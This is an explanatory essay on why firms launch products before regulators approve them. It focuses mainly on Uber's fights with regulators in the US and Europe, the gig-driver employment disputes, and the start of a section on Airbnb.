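# Deploying Ahead of Regulation: Why It Works in Some Sectors and Fails in Others, and What to Expect for AI

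## What deploying ahead of regulation means and what is said to make it work

Deploying ahead of regulation is a business strategy in which a firm offers a product to the public before rules for it exist, or before obtaining a permission that existing rules may require. The firm counts on lawmakers changing the law in its favour or officials not enforcing it. Its best-known users are the ride-hailing company Uber and the short-term rental company Airbnb, whose growth in the 2010s made the strategy common among technology startups. Developers of AI products for medicine, finance and aviation now face the same choice of whether to seek permission before selling.

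The practice is much older than the internet. *Spontaneous Deregulation* (Edelman and Geradin, 2016) gives the example of Britain's early motorists. From 1865 Parliament limited mechanical vehicles to two miles an hour in towns and four elsewhere, and required an attendant to carry a red flag at least 60 yards in front. A few drivers ignored the law and risked fines of up to £10, more than $1,100 in 2015 money. As people grew used to cars, support for the rules waned, and Parliament loosened them considerably in 1896, after thirty-one years. Internet companies have tried to get the same result in two or three years. *Strategic Law Avoidance Using the Internet* (Wu, 2017) places Uber and its contemporaries late in a challenge to law that began online some twenty years earlier.

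### Where the law stands when the firm starts

Sometimes no specific rule applies to a new product. The general law of fraud and negligence covers it, but no agency has to approve it and no statute mentions it. In other cases, called legal gray areas, it is unclear whether existing law covers or forbids the product. DraftKings and FanDuel, two American companies that run fantasy sports contests with entry fees and prizes, grew in a gray area because they could argue that picking an imaginary team was not gambling under state law. Sometimes a rule plainly forbids the product. When the electric-car maker Tesla began selling directly to drivers, many American states required manufacturers to sell through independent dealers.

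Firms have good reason to blur the line between what the law leaves unclear and what it forbids. The law professors Barry and Pollman (2016) observe in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* that a determined entrepreneur can often create a legal gray area. Even when a statute's wording covers the product, the company can say that the drafters were not thinking of a business that did not yet exist. The investor Marc Andreessen once repeated a lawyer's advice that agencies would fight over who regulated bitcoin, since officials could regard it as a currency, a commodity or a security, and that the venture capitalist's job was to "sneak through the fight".

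How much time a firm gains this way depends on whether it needs approval before it sells. Under prior approval, a firm may not offer a product until a regulator has licensed, cleared or certified it, so an official who does nothing has in effect refused. In many American cities, for example, a taxi needs a medallion, a permit that the city issues in very limited numbers. Under after-the-fact enforcement, a firm may sell until a regulator or court acts against it. DraftKings and FanDuel had each spent more than $100 million on television advertising, and were signing up tens of thousands of users a day, before New York's attorney general ordered them to stop in November 2015. Both companies sued and kept operating in the meantime.

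A prior-approval rule is weak if the regulator is unwilling to enforce it. Enforcement discretion is a regulator's choice not to enforce a rule it has the power to enforce. Virginia's motor vehicle department once ordered Uber to stop operating in the state. After hundreds of customers had emailed the responsible official and Uber had hired a team of lobbyists, the state's transportation secretary told the department to leave the drivers alone, although no statute had changed. Barry and Pollman remark that, for the entrepreneur, a credible promise not to enforce a law is just as good as an amendment to it. That perhaps overstates the promise's value, since a new secretary can withdraw it without asking the legislature.

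Regulatory sandboxes and preemption also affect the contest between firms and regulators. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator waives or relaxes rules for a supervised trial. Pollman's *The Rise of Regulatory Affairs in Innovative Startups* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) points to Britain and Australia, whose financial regulators let firms test products under defined exemptions. A firm in a sandbox has asked first, so it has not deployed ahead of regulation, but it reaches customers sooner than full approval would allow. Preemption occurs when a higher level of government overrides the rules of a lower one. Michael Kang's *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) gives the example of Austin, Texas, where Uber and Lyft lost a 2016 public vote on the city's rules, 56 percent to 44, and withdrew. State legislators later overrode the city and gave the companies the treatment they wanted.

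It is hard to say simply whether Uber won or lost in Austin, because success involves three questions: whether the firm kept operating, whether the law was changed to allow it, and on whose terms. Uber stopped operating there for a time, but the law was changed, largely on the companies' terms. The third question is the easiest to overlook. When New Jersey amended its dealership law for Tesla in 2015, the press called it a huge victory, but the amendment allowed at most four outlets and covered only zero-emission vehicle makers that the state had licensed before 2014, which in practice meant Tesla alone. Elio Motors, a startup planning a $6,800, 84-mile-per-gallon car, gained nothing.

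### Pollman and Barry's theory

Most discussion of why the strategy works starts from the article that coined the term regulatory entrepreneurship, which means going into a business whose plan depends to a significant degree on getting the law changed. This overlaps with deploying ahead of regulation, but a firm can do one without the other. ResponsibleOhio was a regulatory entrepreneur that tried to change the law before selling anything. It spent over $20 million on a ballot measure, which voters rejected, to legalise marijuana and reserve the growing of it to its own backers. A firm can also launch where no rule exists and hope that none arrives. Regulatory entrepreneurship and deploying ahead of regulation both differ from regulatory arbitrage, in which a firm takes the law as given and rearranges a transaction so that a more lenient rule covers it.

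Barry and Pollman first argue that a firm operating without permission needs users who will complain if officials take the product away. It has to gain them quickly, before regulators catch up. A software company can do this because adding a customer costs it almost nothing. An advertising agency tailors its work to each client, so it would still be small when regulators caught up. With enough users, a firm may become too big to ban, meaning that officials find prohibition too politically damaging.

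Having many users is not enough. The firm must also be able to contact them and get them to act. According to this account, frequent use helps because each use of an app is a chance to pass on a message. Knowing where users live also helps, because legislators listen to their own constituents more than to strangers, and a company that has addresses can send each complaint to the right office. Users must also care enough to act. People who earn part of their living through the product probably will, but those who merely find it convenient may not.

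The range of incomes matters because a campaign needs both influence and public sympathy. Barry and Pollman draw on studies by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who found that American policy is hard to change and that change is most likely when high earners want it. Affluent users therefore bring influence, but people of modest means more often attract sympathy. Barry and Pollman borrow an old joke of political economy, in which Baptists support a ban on liquor sales out of principle and bootleggers support it for profit, and describe the successful firms as "bootleggers who create their own Baptists". Tesla had trouble finding sympathetic users because its cheapest car had until recently cost $70,000.

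Few businesses meet all of these requirements. Platforms, which take a fee for matching buyers with sellers, come closest, but many of them are easy to bypass after the first match. Once a customer has found a good hairdresser through an app, for example, the two can arrange later appointments without it. Uber avoids this problem because a passenger wants whichever driver is nearest.

The legal risk depends largely on the penalty. A civil fine is a cost of doing business, and if it is low enough, the firm may never need to get the law changed. Prison for executives is a stronger deterrent. Running an unlicensed money-transfer business is a felony in some states, which has made payment startups more cautious.

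State and local rules are easier for a firm to fight than national ones. They can change faster, which matters to a startup with only so many months of capital. Influence also costs less. Two months before the 2013 election, candidates for mayor of New York had raised about $35 million between them, whereas the two presidential campaigns of 2012 spent roughly a billion dollars each. Perhaps more important, a firm facing fifty states or hundreds of cities can choose where and when to fight, and can lose in several places and still have a business, whereas it gets only one attempt at a national rule.

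Having many users also does little to help a firm in front of a judge. Mayors and legislators worry about re-election, and so do many state judges, but federal trial and appeal judges serve for life. A long lawsuit can still help the firm by giving it time to sign up more customers.

The third part of the theory is that startups are better placed to do this than established firms, which have profits and a reputation to protect. A startup has little to lose, and its investors expect years of losses anyway. The main exception is Google, which took up driverless cars while running a very profitable search engine. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* attributes this partly to a share structure that left the founders in control whatever other investors thought. The print version (Pollman and Barry, 2017), which reverses the order of the names, summarizes the conditions: well-funded, scalable, connected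 startups with mass appeal have the advantage, especially when they challenge state and local law and do so through politics instead of the courts.

### Napster, Aereo and two exceptions

The evidence for the legal conditions comes largely from failures. Napster, a service through which people copied music files from one another's computers, had many users. The record industry's trade association sued it in federal court for its part in copyright infringement. The publicity brought in more users, but Napster still lost the case and went bankrupt. Grokster, Kazaa and LimeWire had similar legal problems. Aereo, which streamed broadcast television to subscribers over the internet, lobbied Congress and the Federal Communications Commission before and after the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2014. Neither gave it what it wanted, and it also went bankrupt.

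But some companies have won at the national level. The makers of the first home video recorders faced a copyright suit that could have ended their business, and after oral argument most Supreme Court justices were still inclined to find infringement. In 1984 the Court ruled for the manufacturers. Federal Express, founded in 1971, began lobbying hard for the deregulation of air cargo in 1976 and won it in 1977, which is very fast for a federal statute. Barry and Pollman attribute this to luck as much as skill. The company's largest competitor, Flying Tiger Line, switched to its side. Flying Tiger was based in the district of the congressman who chaired the House aviation subcommittee, which had blocked earlier attempts at deregulation. Alfred Kahn, who headed the agency that regulated the industry, was also an ally.

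Federal Express is an exception in another respect, because it did not deploy ahead of regulation. It first tried to work within the existing rules, found that it could not prosper under them, and then asked for them to be changed, which they were.

Napster and Aereo do not quite establish what the theory needs, because any of three things could have been fatal to them: the law was national, federal judges decided the cases, and the plaintiffs were private companies with a right to sue. Kang thinks the last was decisive, because the strategy works when enforcement is up to a government, which has to answer to voters, and offers little protection against a competitor or injured customer who can sue without anyone's permission. The taxi industry's experience fits this reading. According to Edelman and Geradin, more than a dozen taxi associations, fleet owners and operators sued Uber in the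 United States, and judges dismissed almost all the cases on procedural grounds, often because they thought only regulators could enforce the rules. Unlike the record companies, the taxi companies did not own the right they were suing over. The list of conditions should therefore include who is entitled to sue, at least beside the level of government and arguably above it.

### Conditions that others add

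Omari Simmons, reviewing the article for Jotwell in 2018, counts the unpopularity of the rule among the conditions. The most exposed rules are those that protect existing businesses more than the public. Such rules survive because the few people who benefit fight hard for them, while everyone else loses only a little. Few voters know that such a rule exists until somebody offers them the service without it. Occupational licensing is the standard example. Fewer than 5 percent of Americans worked in jobs that required a licence in 1950, and by the mid-2010s more than 30 percent did. In Utah, one would-be hair braider faced nearly two years of school and $16,000 in tuition.

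Kang uses electric scooters to show what happens without a disliked incumbent to replace. Bird and Lime put rental scooters on American streets without local permission, openly imitating Uber, and within a year of launch they had reached 125 cities and 10 million rides. They did as well as anyone on rapid growth, but they displaced no unpopular industry, created no large class of drivers who depended on them for income, and left scooters obstructing pavements. Cities impounded the scooters and restricted the companies, and the public protested less than it had on behalf of ride-hailing firms.

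The kind of harm also matters. Edelman, who was then at Harvard Business School and advising companies that compete with large platforms, wrote with Geradin for managers who feared being undercut. They ask whether the law protects an industry's consumers unnecessarily, whether software and short training can replace its workers' skill, and whether its rules protect third parties. An industry is most exposed when the answer to all three is yes.

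Their argument about consumers depends on whether people can detect bad service and bear its consequences. A passenger can see that a car is dirty, and the risk of riding in an unsafe one seems modest in most American cities, but few people would accept heart surgery from an unqualified practitioner. As an example of technology replacing skill, they note that London's black-cab drivers once had an unrivalled knowledge of the city, but anyone with a phone map can now get from Piccadilly to Putney.

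Rules that protect third parties are easier to evade than rules that protect customers, according to the paper. If a city requires special fire-safety equipment in short-term rentals, it may be unclear whether the platform or the host has to install it. Neither does, the guest gets the saving as a lower price, and the neighbour who bears the risk has no say in the transaction. Such rules are easier to evade only while the harm is difficult to trace. A scooter left across a pavement also harms third parties, but it can be traced to the company whose name is on it.

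The last condition is said to be a lack of chokepoints, which are licensed or cautious parties the firm depends on, such as banks, insurers, hospitals or airports, through which a regulator can stop it. Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu made an early version of the argument in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), which held that governments unable to reach a distant website can put pressure on service providers and payment companies within their borders. Kerr (2007) reviewed the book in *Enforcing Law Online* and found its case that law can be enforced online persuasive, though he thought the real dynamics more complicated than so short a book suggests. A company whose suppliers are thousands of private people with cars or spare rooms has few chokepoints, whereas one whose product only a hospital can use meets one at every sale, and the hospital's lawyers may refuse the product long before any regulator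 has formed an opinion.

### Whether the strategy is a good thing

It is reasonably clear that firms that deploy first can force officials to make a decision they would otherwise have put off, but whether the decision is better as a result is still disputed.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defends the practice in *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance* (2020). He uses "evasive entrepreneurs" to mean people who use new technology to get around rules they consider outdated or unreasonable, and he regards them as a check on government. Legislatures seldom repeal old rules unprompted, and a working product that people already use gives legislators a reason to reconsider those rules.

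Kang reaches a similar position from democratic theory. Had Uber waited for permission, he argues, regulators might have stopped ride-hailing before the public knew what it was. Because the company went ahead, people could try the service and form opinions that officials then had to take into account. Kang calls this a quasi-referendum, drawing on Wu, who described an adversarial process in which the public can re-examine whether a law's purposes still matter. Kang does not think companies always win or always should, and on his argument the process can succeed even when the company loses. New Yorkers came to know Airbnb through rising rents and noisy neighbours, which strengthened support for strict enforcement.

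Critics doubt that officials are really hearing from the public. Stemler argues that internet companies mobilise their users, partly by exploiting irrational behaviour, to obtain favourable law and entrench their own dominance. She calls this platform advocacy and argues that it threatens deliberative democracy. Simmons, in his Jotwell review, asks whether it is regulatory capture by another route. He also argues that delay for careful study is better than a hasty decision by officials who do not yet understand the technology. Edelman and Geradin point to people whom the old rules protected and the new services do not, such as wheelchair users. Most American taxi fleets had to provide for them, and Uber did not. Edelman later urged regulators to shut Uber down.

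Pollman and Barry, who originated the theory, mostly avoid taking a side. In their summary for the University of Oxford's law faculty (2017), they write that the verdict may vary by context. Their longer article is more useful because it identifies circumstances in which popularity is weak evidence of merit. One is when the harm falls outside the jurisdiction. If a town relaxes its limits on river pollution, its own voters may approve, but the towns downstream have no vote. Another is when users of a product do not look after their own interests well, as with gambling. A third is when people have too little information to tell what they are giving up.

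These exceptions suggest that Kang's referendum is a fair test only of services that users can judge for themselves. Passengers can judge a taxi ride every time they take one. But if a medical test is wrong one time in fifty, the patient who gets the wrong result feels just as well served as the others.

### Entering now or waiting

The conditions can be put together in a simple comparison of expected value, meaning each outcome's worth multiplied by its probability and then summed. Suppose a firm that enters now earns G before anyone enforces the law against it. With probability p the law then comes to allow the product, and the firm keeps a market worth V. Otherwise it pays a penalty F and suffers a cost of exclusion X, which covers the write-off of what it has built and the damage to its chances of ever getting a licence. Entering now is worth

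G + pV − (1 − p)(F + X).

A firm that waits has a probability q of being able to deploy lawfully later. Deploying then would be worth W after the expense of getting approval, so waiting is worth qW. The figures below, in millions of dollars, are invented and only show how the parts interact.

| | Mild harm, local market | Severe harm, national market |
|---|---|---|
| Gain before enforcement (G) | 20 | 20 |
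| Chance of legalisation after early entry (p) | 60% | 10% |
| Value if legalised (V) | 200 | 500 |
| Penalty (F) | 10 | 100 |
| Cost of exclusion (X) | 10 | 300 |
| Chance of a lawful opening after waiting (q) | 40% | 50% |
| Value of that opening (W) | 80 | 300 |
| **Worth of entering now** | **132** | **−290** |
| **Worth of waiting** | **32** | **150** |
| Chance of legalisation needed to justify entry | about 15% | about 59% |

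In the local market, a 15 percent chance of legalisation is enough to justify entry. In the national market, the firm would need better than even odds, but its chance is only one in ten. Slow enforcement would not make national entry worthwhile either, because with everything else unchanged, the firm would have to earn $460 million before anyone stopped it. The local firm has a further advantage that the table leaves out. It can enter one city after another, and each city that legalises makes the next more likely to do so, so p rises as the firm grows.

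Harm to customers or neighbours enters the formula only to the extent that it raises the penalty, raises the cost of exclusion or lowers the chance of legalisation. Harm that is hard to trace does none of these, so a firm may find it profitable to enter a market that everyone else would prefer it to stay out of.

The comparison also assumes that the firm can pay. Suppose the company considering the severe-harm market is a startup that has only $50 million to lose and cannot afford the approval process, so waiting is worth nothing to it. Its loss on failure is then $50 million instead of $400 million, entering is worth $25 million, and a 5 or 6 percent chance of legalisation is enough to justify the attempt, even though the product is no safer. Yishan Wong, a Silicon Valley investor whom Barry and Pollman quote, gave founders much the same advice: unless the business is doing something "morally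 egregious", its officers risk little beyond the company itself. A larger fine would not change the startup's calculation, because it already could not pay the smaller one, but a prison sentence might, because the founders would still face it after the company went bankrupt.

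## Ride-hailing

Uber opened in San Francisco in 2010 as UberCab, an app for summoning a limousine with a professional driver. That October, two agencies ordered it to stop: the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency, which regulates the city's taxis, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses limousines across the state. A petition by mikerowan, *Let UberCab be Uber*, urged users to speak up so that lawmakers would praise innovation instead of stifling it. The company dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating.

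Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time, denied that the company was breaking the law. In an interview discussed in Techdirt's *Uber's CEO*, he argued that taxi companies had such a hold over regulators that anyone who asked permission in advance, even for something legal, would "never get it". He had a reasonable case that Uber was legal as long as its drivers held limousine licences. Lyft and Sidecar had a much weaker one when they began arranging paid rides in San Francisco in 2012 with ordinary people driving their own cars.

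### California creates a legal category

In November 2012 the California Public Utilities Commission announced penalties of $20,000 each for Lyft, Sidecar and Uber for operating without authority (CPUC, 2012). Five weeks later the commission began work on new rules, and in 2013 its enforcement division signed settlements that let all three companies operate in the meantime. Uber's rivals were using unlicensed drivers, but Uber had not yet done so. In April 2013 Kalanick announced that Uber would use them too, in any city where regulators had taken no action against a competitor for doing so.

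The companies did badly in the legal argument that followed. Uber told the commission that it was not a passenger carrier and that state law shielded internet-based services from regulation. Sidecar called itself a technology platform that helped people share rides. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, replied in its *Reply Comments to Order Instituting Rulemaking* (2013) that hailing a car electronically does not change the nature of the service. The highway patrol added that a "donation" to a driver is still payment.

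The commission sided with the agencies on this point. CPUC's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013) found that the companies carried passengers for money and that the commission had a duty to regulate them. But it created a new category, the transportation network company, for any firm that uses an app to connect passengers with drivers who use their own vehicles. Each company needs a permit, but its drivers do not. The company must also carry insurance, train its drivers, check their criminal records and enforce a zero-tolerance policy on drugs and alcohol.

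Uber lost the argument over what kind of company it was but got nearly everything else it wanted. In *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward* (2013), it welcomed the draft rules, which put no limit on fares or on the number of cars. San Francisco's taxi drivers, by contrast, had to attend four days of taxi school, pass an exam and take a further day of training. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Memo to Supervisor Mar* lists 1,976 taxis in the city and puts the ride-hailing companies at 5,000 to 10,000, which may mean cars or drivers. Either way, ride-hailing had probably outgrown the taxi trade.

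### Growing faster than enforcement

Cutting prices was the simplest way to grow. Uber cut fares by a quarter in San Francisco and Los Angeles and paid its drivers the difference. The purpose was partly political. A member of the California State Assembly who sponsored a bill to regulate Uber told a reporter that the company wanted to become "the bully you didn't want to mess with" (quoted in Barry and Pollman).

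Paying drivers' fines addressed the risk that enforcement would scare drivers away. Cities usually enforce taxi rules by ticketing individual drivers on the street, and a few well-publicised tickets may deter the rest. Suppose inspectors catch one trip in 500 and the fine is $1,000. A driver working evenings for extra money may well decide that the risk is too great, but a company that pays every fine spends an average of only $2 a trip. In France, Uber's general manager publicly told drivers to bring their fines to the company.

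Uber also made its drivers harder to catch. Mike Isaac of The New York Times reported in 2017 that the company had used a tool called Greyball in cities including Portland, Oregon, to identify officials who were trying to hail cars in order to penalise the drivers. Uber's app then showed those officials imaginary cars, or none.

Portland is also the clearest example of entry through the suburbs. In 2014 Uber launched in Vancouver, Washington, across the river, and then in several of Portland's Oregon suburbs, where the rules were looser. A city cannot regulate services in neighbouring towns, and its residents soon wonder why people ten miles away have a service they lack. That December Uber started in Portland itself without permission, and more than 7,000 people signed a petition in its favour in the first four hours. The city sued. Uber suspended the service within two weeks in return for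 a promise of new rules, and the city let it return the following spring.

Such petitions were the most visible part of Uber's campaigns. When Illinois legislators passed a restrictive bill, the company put an appeal on the opening screen of its app and collected 25,000 signatures in an hour. The governor vetoed the bill, and Uber's lobbyists then prevented an override. According to *Strategies for Disruptive Influence* (Pinkham, 2018), 90,000 signatures helped persuade Toronto's council to let Uber operate. In Calgary only 14,000 people signed, or 1.2 percent of the population, and the effort failed. The business scholars Guy Holburn and Davin Raiha, whose research Pinkham describes, thought this was predictable because Calgary's taxi industry was popular and Uber had ignored the polls. It is hard to tell how much the petitions achieved by themselves, because a company that can collect 90,000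 signatures in a city is already popular there, and councillors might have known that without a petition.

### New York, 2015 and 2018

In 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting the growth of large car services in New York to a very low rate while the city studied congestion. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app. Passengers who pressed it saw a twenty-five-minute wait for every car, which was how Uber portrayed service under the proposal, and then a petition against it. Uber also offered free rides to people who would protest at City Hall, and T-shirts and sandwiches to passers-by who joined them. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and in July the mayor dropped the plan.

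The city went ahead three years later, in August 2018, when the City Council halted most new licences for app-based and other hired cars for a year. It exempted wheelchair-accessible vehicles and told the taxi commission to set minimum pay for drivers. Uber again asked its riders to object, without success.

Both proposals limited the number of cars, so the different outcomes must come from what changed between 2015 and 2018. The city's fleet of for-hire vehicles had grown from about 63,000 to more than 100,000, so the congestion de Blasio had warned of was now easy to see. Several drivers had killed themselves, some of them deep in debt. Perhaps most important, many drivers had changed sides. The 2015 cap threatened people who hoped to start driving for Uber, but by 2018 those people were already competing with one another for passengers, and a freeze on new licences protected their income.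 People who earn a living through a product do fight for it, as Barry and Pollman expected, but their interests can diverge from the company's once it has recruited enough of them.

New York could impose a cap because it had never given up licensing the cars. Occhiuto (2025), in *Regulators can determine the degree of disruption*, describes how officials in New York, Chicago and San Francisco responded to Uber. In each city, regulators first tried to block the company, which had enough money to ignore them, and then another official or agency found a way to let it in. Chicago's elected lawmakers overruled a hostile licensing department and wrote a new law. In San Francisco, the state commission used the uncertainty about app-based dispatch to claim authority over the industry from the hostile city agency. New York's taxi commission was more sympathetic and stretched its existing rules for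 "black cars", the city's pre-booked car services, to cover Uber.

These black-car rules were stricter than any that Chicago or California wrote for ride-hailing, and Occhiuto finds that New York regulates ride-hailing more heavily as a result. In July 2014 the state attorney general went to court, complaining that Lyft had "simply waltzed into New York", and Lyft agreed to launch with drivers who held city licences. In California the state sets the rules and the company holds the permit, so San Francisco had no licences to freeze.

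Occhiuto's study suggests that uncertainty about who regulates a product can be as valuable to a firm as uncertainty about whether the product is legal. The firm needs to win over only one body with a plausible claim to be in charge, rather than the whole government. But he studied three cities where Uber stayed, so his work cannot show how often regulators keep a company out.

### Austin and the state legislatures

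In Austin, Uber and Lyft found their ally in the state government. The city had decided to require fingerprint checks on drivers. The companies preferred name-based background checks and spent more than $8 million on a 2016 vote to replace the rule. They lost and withdrew, presumably expecting residents to miss them. But smaller companies such as Fasten, Fare and the non-profit RideAustin moved in and accepted the fingerprint checks, so the departure put less pressure on the city council than Uber and Lyft may have hoped.

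It also weakened their claim that the rule was unworkable, but in May 2017 Texas passed a law that moved regulation of ride-hailing from cities to the state and did not require fingerprints. Uber and Lyft returned within days. Within a year, Fasten and Fare, which had complied with the city's rule, had both left the market.

By the end of 2017, about forty states had overridden their cities' ride-hailing rules to some degree. This suited the companies because taxi owners' influence is mostly local. Taxi owners donate to mayors and know council members, whereas a state legislator from a rural district has few taxi constituents to offend. A single state law also saves the companies from lobbying dozens of cities separately, and it is much harder for a city to reverse than its own ordinance.

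### UberPop and the European courts

Uber's service with unlicensed drivers, called UberPop in Europe, failed in most of the large countries where the company tried it. In October 2014, France passed a law that made organising such a service a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Uber kept advertising UberPop on the radio and paying drivers' fines. In June 2015, after taxi drivers had blocked roads around Paris, the police detained two of its executives. Uber had kept the service running despite ordinary fines for over a year, but it suspended UberPop within a week once its managers faced prison. A court later fined Uber €800,000, half of it suspended, and fined both executives.

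A Dutch court ruled against UberPop in December 2014, and Uber ended the service in 2015. *Institutional Entrepreneurship in the Platform Economy*, a study of Uber's Dutch campaign, attributes the failure to the difficulty of turning "pragmatic legitimacy" into a change in the law. Pragmatic legitimacy is the support a product gets because people find it useful. Uber had this support in Amsterdam, as it did in Chicago. But the Dutch taxi law was national and well established, and the study finds that Uber's efforts to change it did not fit together.

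In *Regulating Uber* (2018), the political scientist Kathleen Thelen compares the United States, Germany and Sweden. She argues that Uber provoked a different dispute in each country because it disrupted different arrangements and brought different groups together. In American cities the dispute set consumers against a taxi monopoly, which suited Uber well. Germans treated it as a question of fair competition, and taxi associations, officials and unions defended the existing rules. Sweden had deregulated taxis in 1990, so there was no monopoly to attack, and the dispute turned to drivers who paid no tax on their earnings. Uber withdrew UberPop, its service using unlicensed drivers, from Germany and Sweden and continued there with licensed drivers.

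Thelen's account explains why American riders were such effective allies for Uber, but it is less useful for separating the effects of politics from those of legal procedure. German taxi operators, unlike most of their American counterparts, could sue Uber directly for unfair competition, and in 2015 they won a nationwide ban on UberPop. A single competitor that can sue may therefore be enough to stop a newcomer, even without a broad coalition against it.

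The most important European case began when a taxi drivers' association in Barcelona sued Uber for unfair competition. The Spanish judge asked the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whether Uber was an online intermediary, which EU law would protect from many national restrictions, or a transport company, which each country could regulate as it liked. In December 2017 the court held that Uber provided a transport service. It reasoned that Uber's drivers would not have reached their passengers without the app, and that the company had decisive influence over the conditions of the ride, including the maximum fare.

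Uber had made much the same argument to the CPUC in 2013. Losing it in California did the company little harm, because the commission wanted ride-hailing to continue. Losing it in Europe ended Uber's best chance of preemption, since a ruling in its favor would have overridden taxi laws in every member state at once. The ruling had little practical effect, because Uber had already switched to licensed drivers in most of the EU. By the three tests of success, Uber kept operating in Europe, but mostly under laws it had failed to change.

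In London the dispute was about Uber's conduct. Uber had held a licence there since 2012, and in September 2017 the city's transport authority refused to renew it, citing, among other things, how the company reported crimes and vetted drivers. English law let Uber keep operating until a court had heard its appeal, so Pinkham's article is probably too generous in crediting the reprieve to a petition signed by more than 850,000 people. By the hearing in June 2018, Uber had changed its practices and conceded that the refusal had been right at the time. The court gave it a fifteen-month licence. The authority refused to renew that licence in 2019, after finding that unauthorised drivers had carried passengers by putting their photographs on other drivers' accounts. A court restored the licence in 2020. London shows how much a regulator can obtain from a company that has to renew its licence every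 few years.

### Could Uber have waited?

FIU Business' *Uber Jumped in; Others Won't Succeed if They Don't* describes a study of Uber's entry into San Francisco, New York, Portland and Austin. The researchers analysed 1,258 documents covering 2008 to 2018, from court filings to company blogs. Arun Kumaraswamy, who led the study, concluded: "You just can't wait for regulators to give you permission". He argues that a company has to enter the market, win over customers and use them to convince officials that the service is needed and safe. He adds that many of a new service's problems come to light only when it operates. That is a fair point about taxi rides, where most problems are small and soon noticed.

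The study probably could not have reached any other conclusion. It covers only Uber, in four cities where the company was operating by 2018, so the sample could not include firms that waited and prospered or firms that entered early and failed. Even within the sample the evidence is mixed, because Uber negotiated agreements with the authorities in some of the cities and still did well.

For other companies, money seems to have mattered at least as much as timing. Sidecar offered rides with unlicensed drivers before Uber did, but it closed at the end of 2015 because it could not match its rivals' spending. Hailo, an app that took the more cautious approach of working with licensed taxis, left North America in 2014 for similar reasons.

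Singapore's government offered more certainty sooner. Li, Taeihagh and de Jong (2018) recount in *The Governance of Risks in Ridesharing* that Uber and its regional rival Grab operated freely there from 2013. Taxi drivers complained, but a ban would have clashed with the government's programme to promote new technology. In November 2014 the transport authority announced rules for taxi-booking apps, and Parliament passed them into law the following May. The apps had to register, use drivers with taxi licences and show all charges before the ride. A firm that waited for clear rules would have lost less than two years, but it would have faced two competitors that already had the drivers, and passengers choose whichever app has a car nearby. Waiting probably hurts a firm most in markets of this kind, which is a narrower claim than the one in the four-city study.

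### The contest over drivers

Permission to operate left open how the companies should treat their drivers. Ride-hailing firms class them as independent contractors, who are in business for themselves and generally have no right to a minimum wage, overtime or sick pay. This is central to the strategy of rapid growth, because a company that owes its drivers nothing between rides can add thousands of them at almost no cost.

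In 2019 California passed a law that presumed workers to be employees unless the hiring company could show, among other things, that their work lay outside its usual business. That is hard for a company that sells rides to show about its drivers. Uber, Lyft and several delivery firms responded with Proposition 22, a ballot measure to keep their drivers as contractors, and spent about $200 million on it. The measure passed in November 2020 with nearly 59 percent of the vote. Drivers got some benefits in exchange, including a guarantee of 120 percent of the minimum wage, though the guarantee covers only time spent on a trip or on the way to a passenger. The legislature can amend the measure only by a seven-eighths majority.

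Drivers and a union challenged Proposition 22, and a trial judge struck it down in 2021. An appeal court reversed most of that decision, and the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the measure in July 2024. The justices decided only whether voters could legislate on a matter connected with workers' compensation, over which the state constitution gives the legislature special power. They did not decide whether drivers work like employees.

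Drivers have since gained a good deal without becoming employees. In 2025 California passed AB 1340, which lets them form a union while remaining contractors. Uber and Lyft dropped their opposition as part of a deal that also reduced the insurance they must carry against uninsured motorists. Under the law, a union with the support of 10 percent of active drivers receives a list of all the others, and with 30 percent it can seek recognition (Wolverton, 2026, *SEIU-backed group takes big step in unionizing Uber, Lyft drivers*). The California Gig Workers Union reached 30 percent in August 2026. Uber called the law "a historic compromise" (Turner, 2026, *California Uber, Lyft drivers win union recognition*). The state labour board has since recognised the union (Leathley, 2026, *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official*). Recognition does not guarantee a contract, and Amazon and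 Starbucks have so far kept their unionised workers from reaching a first one (Kreidler, 2026, *CA Rideshare Drivers Are Set for Union Certification*).

European drivers did better in court, at least at first. The UK Supreme Court ruled in February 2021 that Uber's drivers were "workers", a status between employee and contractor that carries a right to the minimum wage and holiday pay. That September an Amsterdam court went further and ruled that Uber's drivers in the Netherlands were employees. *Another win for workers* (Toh, 2021) emphasises the court's reasoning that a company can exercise an employer's authority over drivers through an algorithm. Uber appealed, and in 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court held that some drivers may be employees while others are not.

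The EU is trying to settle the matter by legislation with its Platform Work Directive. Under the directive, each member country must treat app workers as employees by default wherever a platform directs what they do, and it is up to the company to show that they are not. National governments had twice rejected earlier compromises. Fortune (2024) reported that they agreed in March 2024 only because the new text left the most important decisions to them, including when a worker counts as an employee. They gave final approval that October, with only Germany abstaining (De La Feld, 2024, *The EU directive on riders and digital workers passes its final hurdle*).

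Governments had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only four met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had acted by December 1, and the fourth appears to be Lithuania, based on Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. France is preparing a law. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), which criticises the delay.

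The late governments may be fined, as Germany was in 2025, when the EU's court ordered it to pay €34 million for its delay over an earlier directive on whistle-blowers. But laws already in force are a greater risk to the companies. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers. When California tried to stop Uber in 2012, it fined the company $20,000.

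## Short-term rentals

Airbnb also started in San Francisco, in 2008, and at first did as well there as Uber. It takes a fee for matching travellers with hosts, who rent out a room or a whole home. The city banned rentals of under 30 days in most residential buildings but rarely enforced the ban, and thousands of hosts ignored it. In October 2014 the Board of Supervisors legalised short-term rentals on conditions. Hosts had to live in the home for most of the year, register with the city and pay hotel tax, and they could rent it out for at most 90 nights a year while they were away. These terms suited Airbnb because nearly all the duties fell on hosts.

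### San Francisco makes the platforms answerable

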